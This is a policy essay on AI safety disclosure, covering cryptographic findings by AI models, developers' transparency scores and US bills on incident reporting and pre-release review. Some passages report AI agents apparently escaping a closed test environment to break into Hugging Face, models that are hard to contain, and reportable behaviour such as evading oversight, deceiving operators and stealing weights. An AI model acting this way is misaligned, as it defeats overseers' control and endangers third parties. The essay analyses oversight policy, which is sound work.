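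A hash can also fail to keep a short text secret. In late November, someone who had seen one of Anthropic's cryptography papers posted a hash of its title. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* identifies this person as Charles Hoskinson, while The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) names Nadim Kobeissi. By the next morning, somebody had posted a title that produced the same hash, and The Block confirmed the match by repeating the calculation. The title may have been guessed or leaked, but in either case the hash let anyone verify it.

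The usual remedy is a salt, a long random string that the author adds to the text before computing the hash and reveals later. Without one, an attacker who suspected one of 20 classes of flaw in one of 1,000 projects could hash all 20,000 short descriptions in well under a second. Hashing Anthropic's documents is much safer than hashing a title because they include full reproduction steps, whose exact wording nobody could guess.

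Hashes could be useful for safety reports too. A developer could publish a hash of its unredacted system card on the day it released the redacted version. If California's attorney general demanded the original three years later, the hash would show whether anyone had altered it. This would take almost no extra work, since SB 53 already requires developers to keep the originals.

### What developers withhold about hacking and biology tests

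Carlini and colleagues reported models' hacking ability without disclosing secret flaws. They tested the models on flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while the older Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. Their post did not name the projects with unpatched flaws, which made up more than 99% of the flaws found, because Anthropic thought publishing details would be irresponsible.

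Even a description that doesn't name the software can help attackers identify it. The post mentioned an unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers who share a cloud computer. It said that the program was in commercial use and written in a language that normally prevents memory errors, and that the flaw let a customer's machine write outside its own memory. Few programs fit that description, so an attacker in April could have drawn up a short list. Anthropic's dashboard now lists a similar flaw in one of them, Amazon's Firecracker, though it may not be the same flaw.

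System cards can report jailbreaks in much the same way. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 disclosed the existence, class and severity of the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for hacking. Customers can use this information to judge the safeguard without seeing the prompts.

Biology tests are harder to describe safely because the danger can't be patched, as it was in Firefox. A test question that identifies a difficult step in making a pathogen could help someone even without the answer. The institute therefore has good reason to keep its high-risk tests secret, but developers can still publish how many questions they asked, how the model scored and how experts scored on the same questions. Readers who can't see the questions can't tell whether a reassuring score came from a poor test, so someone outside the company needs to read them.

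The reviewer also needs to be free to object. An outside biologist who had read the full results could say in the system card if anything important had been removed, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in were free to do in their report. SB 53 doesn't require such an outside opinion.

### The cryptography findings

Publishing the details of a cryptographic attack is easy to justify if nobody uses the system under attack. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Publication also let others check the results. Matthew Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it worked. The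 AES result, a subtler improvement in speed, was harder to verify.

The papers on lattice problems that Anthropic published on 30 November were also harmless for now, but they caused more trouble. Lattice problems underlie some of the main standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers. The main result was a quantum attack that beats known methods only with keys far larger than anyone uses. But rumours of broken encryption had spread while outside experts and the government were reading the drafts. Kobeissi, a cryptographer with a copy, decided on his own to reassure cryptocurrency owners. He later criticised Anthropic for allowing an "uncontrolled fear cycle", as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports.

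Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more blame on the commentators, who should have waited for the disclosure. An early statement that no system in use was at risk would probably have helped, and it would have given attackers no useful information. But it would set an awkward precedent, because if developers always announce when a finding is harmless, people will take silence to mean that the next one is dangerous.

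A more serious finding became public two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA and other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. The two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the government, and consulted it closely about what to disclose. The table shows what the public knew by then.

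| Grade | Official information | What outsiders inferred or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Weaknesses exist in some cryptography that protects the internet | |
| Class | They are in the underlying mathematics; post-quantum standards are unaffected | Possibly an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer |
| Severity | No immediate threat to the public | One widely used curve, P-256, is "broken" in the cryptographers' sense |
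| Conditions | None | Possibly a very large amount of computing power |
| Working method | None | None |

The official advice revealed some of this, because an agency can hardly tell people what to replace first without hinting at what is weak. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* how the engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred the likely target from which algorithms the NSA flagged in its guidance. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard about P-256 from a source he considered reliable.

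Cryptographers can call a curve "broken" even when the attack on it is still impractical. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes around 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster and would count as a break, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. The number of steps the actual attack takes is secret. Companies could use that number to decide how quickly to act, but a hostile government could also use it to work out how much computing power to buy.

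The companies have withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A rival could use the dates to estimate how long a search takes. Suppose a successful attack is worth $100 million to a spy agency and a search costs $10 million. The search is not worth funding at a 2% chance of success, but it is at 20%. Announcing that weaknesses exist has already improved those odds, and knowing that somebody found one in a week would improve them further.

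### Should the research have paused?

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research and to limit further work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials feared China could steal the work. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention a pause, but they say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

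The NSA's request has a reasonable basis. Every new result gives attackers one more thing to steal, and replacing cryptography takes far longer than installing a patch. Even the two companies, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Replacement also can't protect encrypted messages that someone recorded years ago and could read with a new attack, so a working method may remain dangerous long after everyone has switched.

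By contrast, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

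The chance of rediscovery supports her view. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they don't say whether they found the same ones. If other laboratories had a combined 5% chance each month of finding a given weakness, there would be a 30% chance that at least one had found it after seven months, and a 71% chance after two years. At that rate, secrecy would probably protect organisations that fix the weakness quickly, but not those that take several years.

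A general pause would also stop useful work on the replacements. Anthropic's November papers lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which two of the new standards rely, and raised it in unstructured ones. It is much better to learn this before the whole internet has switched to the new standards. The review group wants AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent. Researchers could keep testing the replacements openly while a small group handled attacks on the systems people use now. That seems better than a complete pause or full publication.

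The government could also say more. Ordinary users only need to know that a problem exists, since *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) just advises them to keep their software up to date. Administrators need to know which algorithms to replace first. Soghoian fears that without solid information they will rush the changes and take important systems down. Attackers have already read the public guesses about P-256, so officially confirming or correcting them would probably help defenders more than attackers.

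Someone other than the NSA should help decide how much detail to publish. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and was using them, and doubts that the government's process for reviewing flaws covers attacks on the underlying mathematics. The NSA also promoted a random number generator with an apparent back door, and NIST dropped the generator from its recommendations in 2014. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that the new discovery is valid, but his agency is also part of an intelligence service. Independent cryptographers could read the full findings under an embargo and tell the public whether the warnings match them.

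## Do developers keep voluntary promises, and would compulsion work better?

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, although apparently no American law required them to. The public can rely on voluntary disclosure only if developers generally do what they promise. Researchers have graded developers on this several times, and the grades have been mediocre. Several members of Congress now want to make disclosure compulsory, but their bills differ on what developers should report and when.

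### How well have developers kept their promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments on safety, security and openness, first from seven companies and then from eight more. Apple joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and co-authors, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had kept the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

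The study graded only what companies had made public, so a company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it could still score zero. Outsiders can't tell that company from one that broke its promise, so the promise gives them little assurance.

The commitments were also narrower than they sounded. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time. A company whose models stayed behind the leaders could say the promises had never applied to it.

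The broader Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The fall probably overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition added questions and graded xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Comparing companies within one year is safer than comparing averages across years.

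In the 2025 index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. The index suggests that these companies share a reason to avoid low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones. If so, public grading can embarrass a low scorer that cares about its reputation, but it won't push the leading developers much further. Some companies do improve without a law. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

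Companies that publish a model's weights are not always open about other things. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The scores also depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked with the graders did considerably better. Many of the points have little to do with danger, so a company could gain some by describing its training data without disclosing how well its model can hack.

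*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* addresses risk more directly. It graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal just by copying each other, but the fact that even this would earn only 52% suggests that the grading was also strict.

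Researchers have hardly begun to study compliance with California's SB 53. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines one part of it, undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. Anyone who has saved old copies of a framework can find an unannounced change, but may not be able to tell whether it was material enough for the law to require an announcement. Comparing copies also can't show whether the developer follows either version.

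None of these studies can include confidential reports. A developer that told CAISI everything but published little would score badly, and polished public documents would earn a good score even if the developer had hidden a bad test result from officials. The low scores are therefore good evidence that voluntary promises leave the public poorly informed, but much weaker evidence about what officials know.

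### What the bills in Congress would require

Five of the main bills would make developers tell the federal government more about their models. The requirements in the first four rows apply to any developer a bill covers, while S. 5601 applies only to large Pentagon suppliers.

| Bill | What triggers disclosure | What the company must provide | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House, June 2026) | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of weights, some near misses | A detailed description, to the Commerce Department | Within 7 days |
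| Secure AI Act, S. 5061 (Senate, July) | A planned release | The weights and the software needed to run the model, to the NSA | 21 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (House, July) | A release, an incident or internal use | A public release report; confidential incident reports and risk summaries | At release; within 72 hours; every three months |
| American AI Security Act (House, November) | A planned release, or deployment after a substantial change | The model, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans, to the NSA | Before release; review lasts 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
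| S. 5601 (Senate, September) | A large Pentagon contract; an acute national security risk | Security measures and security incidents, to the Pentagon | With the bid, then every 90 days; within 72 hours for acute risks |

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first of these on 25 June. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes his argument that the government needs enough information "to act quickly" when something goes wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Their developers would then have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission, even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities,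 such as serious help with biological weapons, before anyone had misused them.

This bill might have helped in the Hugging Face case, because it covers models still in development. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as reason to believe that its agents were escaping control, the report would have been due on 4 July, six days before the agents began breaking in. OpenAI could have cited the bill's exception for behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it, although this test was meant to provoke hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it.

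Under the bill, an incident is a near miss only if luck, rather than the developer's own safeguards, prevented serious harm. If a filter stops a model from stealing its own weights, for example, the near-miss clause doesn't apply, though the clause on theft might. This limit would keep the number of reports down, but officials would learn less about which safeguards had nearly failed.

Moran's bill also tries to protect developers that report honestly. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the company that filed it, and governments couldn't use it to regulate the company. But agencies could use the report to prevent a risk to national security. Export controls exist partly for that purpose, so these protections might not have stopped the Commerce Department from suspending Fable 5. The department could also pass reports to intelligence agencies. The same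 limits would apply there, but they wouldn't bar an agency from using a reported weakness for its own hacking.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, borrows heavily from the state laws but fixes some of their weaknesses. It would count the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model as incidents even if nobody is injured. Developers could still redact what they publish, but they would have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could check whether they had hidden an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret.

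The bill sorts developers by size, using their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a frontier model | Release reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Public safety framework, annual audit, registration, quarterly summaries of internal risks |
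| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed outside organisation reports on its precautions at least every six months |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. For them, the outside organisation would judge whether the precautions were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed its own framework. Birch, the invented developer with the vague framework, could no longer pass just by promising little. But the bill defines adequate precautions as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risks. Nobody can calculate either with much confidence, so much would depend on the assessor's judgement.

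The government could also act on what it learned. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, had criticised SB 53 for lacking this kind of emergency power.

### Reviews before release

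Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, thinks incident reports come too late. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. His Secure AI Act would make developers hand a powerful model to the NSA 21 days before release, but they wouldn't need its approval or have to follow its advice. A company that refused access would face a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) adds that the bill doesn't explain what happens if the NSA hasn't finished in 21 days or the developer disputes its results.

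The American AI Security Act goes further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes it, a developer could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. That is close to a licence, which the president's voluntary framework expressly avoids. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from a slow or obstructive agency, but it could also let a model reach the public because the NSA was too busy to meet the deadline.

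### Rules for Pentagon suppliers

The Pentagon could require disclosure as a condition of buying AI, without a law for the whole industry. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that S. 5601 would cover companies that have or want at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. It would apply only if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that has. The bill is mainly about spies, theft and sabotage, so companies might not have to disclose a model's misbehavior if it didn't compromise the model's own security.

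A company that wants the contract has a good reason to comply, but others can avoid the rule entirely. Anthropic, for example, was not part of the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May. Under this bill, the Pentagon would learn about Anthropic's models only if Anthropic sought a large enough contract or another covered supplier used them.

### Where the bills stand

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse. On 29 September Warner tried to pass a separate bill for mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, through the Senate by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, so the result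 is weak evidence of how many senators supported it.

Cruz doesn't oppose all AI regulation. He was working on a bipartisan bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senate negotiators also wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

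The same conflict over state laws affects the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. She may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

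Democrats will still need Republican votes. They will have 56 senators, but most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 House members, and Democrats have won at least 259 House seats.

Another bill, by Representative Don Beyer, would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms, according to the House text. It would probably provoke the same trade-secret objections as California's AB 2013. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department.

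### Warning officials before a release or an accident

Researchers had proposed reporting schemes before most of these bills existed. Developers know the most about their own models, so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt and co-authors, 2024) proposes that they report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts, adjusting the content to each recipient. It argues that current information would help policymakers write better-targeted rules, and that knowing what rivals had found would help developers make better decisions.

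Another 2024 proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts the procedure for software flaws to dangerous capabilities. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer or an outside tester finds evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a common type of hospital equipment.
2. The finder reports it to a central coordinator.
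3. The coordinator judges how serious it is and passes important reports to those who can prepare a defence, in this case perhaps the health department and the equipment's maker.
4. They investigate further and strengthen the equipment before the model, or a similar one, becomes widely available.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. Gold Eagle already does something similar for individual software flaws, but it wasn't designed to receive a warning that a new model can find thousands of them. Moran's bill comes closer because it would require developers to report a dangerous capability within a week of finding it, and Commerce could then alert other agencies.

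### Models that developers never release

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Officials would learn nothing about such models from a rule that takes effect at release. The Secure AI Act has this weakness because it applies when a developer puts a model on the market, and the American AI Security Act may have it too. Both would also give companies a new reason not to release their best models.

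An internal model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and it can help its developer build a stronger one. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for six months before release, and the model triples the speed of its research. By the release date, the company would have done 18 months of research at its old pace and might already have a much stronger model, so officials who waited for the release report could be reading about an outdated one.

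In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for the same practice. Charnock and colleagues offer a useful list of what such a report could contain, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For example, a developer could report how well the model performs research tasks, how much of the company's research it does unsupervised, how staff monitor it, and who can order it shut down.

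Moran's bill also mentions AI that speeds up AI research, but its wording may exclude most such AI. A developer would have to report a model that had demonstrated this ability "when unprompted". Researchers normally prompt a model by giving it a task, so a company could argue that the bill didn't cover a model that did all its research on request. Deleting "when unprompted" would rule out that argument.

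Developers could report in confidence how much a model speeds up their research, since this is a valuable secret, but officials may find the figures hard to interpret. A model that writes 90% of a company's code might save much less than 90% of staff time, because staff still have to choose the experiments and check the results. Officials would learn more by asking for the same few measurements every quarter and tracking how they changed.

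### The case for compulsion

A law has the advantage of applying even to companies that don't want to disclose anything. The transparency index found a gap of 81 points between IBM and xAI, and eight years of requests might not close it. Ten House members from both parties made a similar argument after the summer's break-ins, calling voluntary self-reporting insufficient in a letter described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

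A law can also set a common standard for reporting. If one developer reports jailbreaks per month and another reports hours of testing, nobody can compare the two. If every developer had to use the same definitions and deadlines, officials could see if one company was having far more trouble than the others. Companies that are frank would suffer less for it, because their rivals would have to report too.

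But a common standard can be too low. In its voluntary report on Hugging Face, OpenAI told the public much more than SB 53 would have required. Companies might decide to disclose only the legal minimum, and a federal minimum that overrode stronger state laws would make this worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change. Trahan's plan to override only weaker state laws would largely meet this objection. Moran's bill would also help by letting an agency revise the list of reportable incidents.

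### Would compelled reports be worth reading?

Once a report can lead to a fine, lawyers will help to write it. They may advise the company to report as vaguely as possible, or to report every trivial event so that nobody can accuse it of hiding something. A duty to report known problems may even discourage the company from looking for them.

Legislators can reduce these problems by asking for specific facts, such as the model's version, the date of discovery and the number of failures in a given number of trials. Moran's bill allows incomplete first reports, so a company needn't wait until it is sure of everything. Its ban on using reports in court gives lawyers less to fear. It also lets Commerce inspect records and compel testimony, which would make it riskier for a company to deliberately avoid learning about problems. Some reports would still be defensive, but if they included the right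 facts, they would be more useful than frank conversations that companies can decline to have.

### The burden on small firms

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics objected to the audits and data-sharing in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Compliance costs can favour large companies. If lawyers, auditors and security staff cost $3 million a year, that would be 15% of the budget of a start-up spending $20 million a year, but under 1% for a company spending $1 billion over three years.

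The thresholds remove most of this objection, since few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. They may even be too generous. The FRONTIER Act treats a company as a large developer only if it meets both a spending test and a revenue test, so one that had spent billions on AI but had almost no revenue would escape the audits and quarterly summaries. Moran's bill uses capability instead of size, so it could cover a small company that fine-tuned an existing model into something dangerous. That seems right in principle, but such a company would need simple forms and probably some free advice.

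### Foreign and open-weight developers

A foreign laboratory with no American offices could put a model's weights online and ignore any fine. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which may legally cover that laboratory, but American officials would struggle to collect a penalty or inspect its records. Gottheimer's separate bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices would reduce the government's exposure to them but would not make their developers disclose anything. Critics can fairly say that American developers would carry a burden that some rivals avoided.

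Voluntary agreements don't reach these laboratories either, but American officials can learn about their models in other ways. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so CAISI can measure its abilities without the developer's cooperation. CAISI can't do this before release, however, when a warning would be most useful. Reports on the leading American models could partly make up for that. If open-weight models usually reach the same level some months later, officials can use a report that a closed model has learned to break into water systems to estimate roughly when an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, will be able to do the same.

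American open-weight developers are easier to reach, and the case for compulsion is strongest for them because they can't recall weights they have published.

### Could officials keep up?

A duty to submit models achieves little if the government doesn't have time to examine them. In a hypothetical but plausible year, six developers each release or substantially change a model every two months, requiring 36 reviews. If the NSA can run two reviews at a time and each takes 30 days, it can finish about 24. Under the American AI Security Act, developers could then release the other 12 models without a completed review. If every review needed the 30-day extension, the NSA would finish only 12, and developers could release two thirds of the models without a completed review.

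If companies lost the right to release a model when the agency missed its deadline, the same shortage would leave them waiting months for an agency with no reason to hurry. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about "unpredictable" oversight and opaque standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Giving the same officials compulsory powers wouldn't by itself make them more consistent.

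The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work to licensed private organisations that the developers hire, and would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registration. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have instead suggested an industry body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay higher salaries than the government can, but it would depend on the companies it supervised.

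Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about tests that use secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers. But most other work needs no clearance, such as checking that a company ran the tests it promised or that a minor update hasn't weakened a safeguard. If private assessors did that work, the NSA in the example could reserve its 24 reviews for the models with the most dangerous new abilities.
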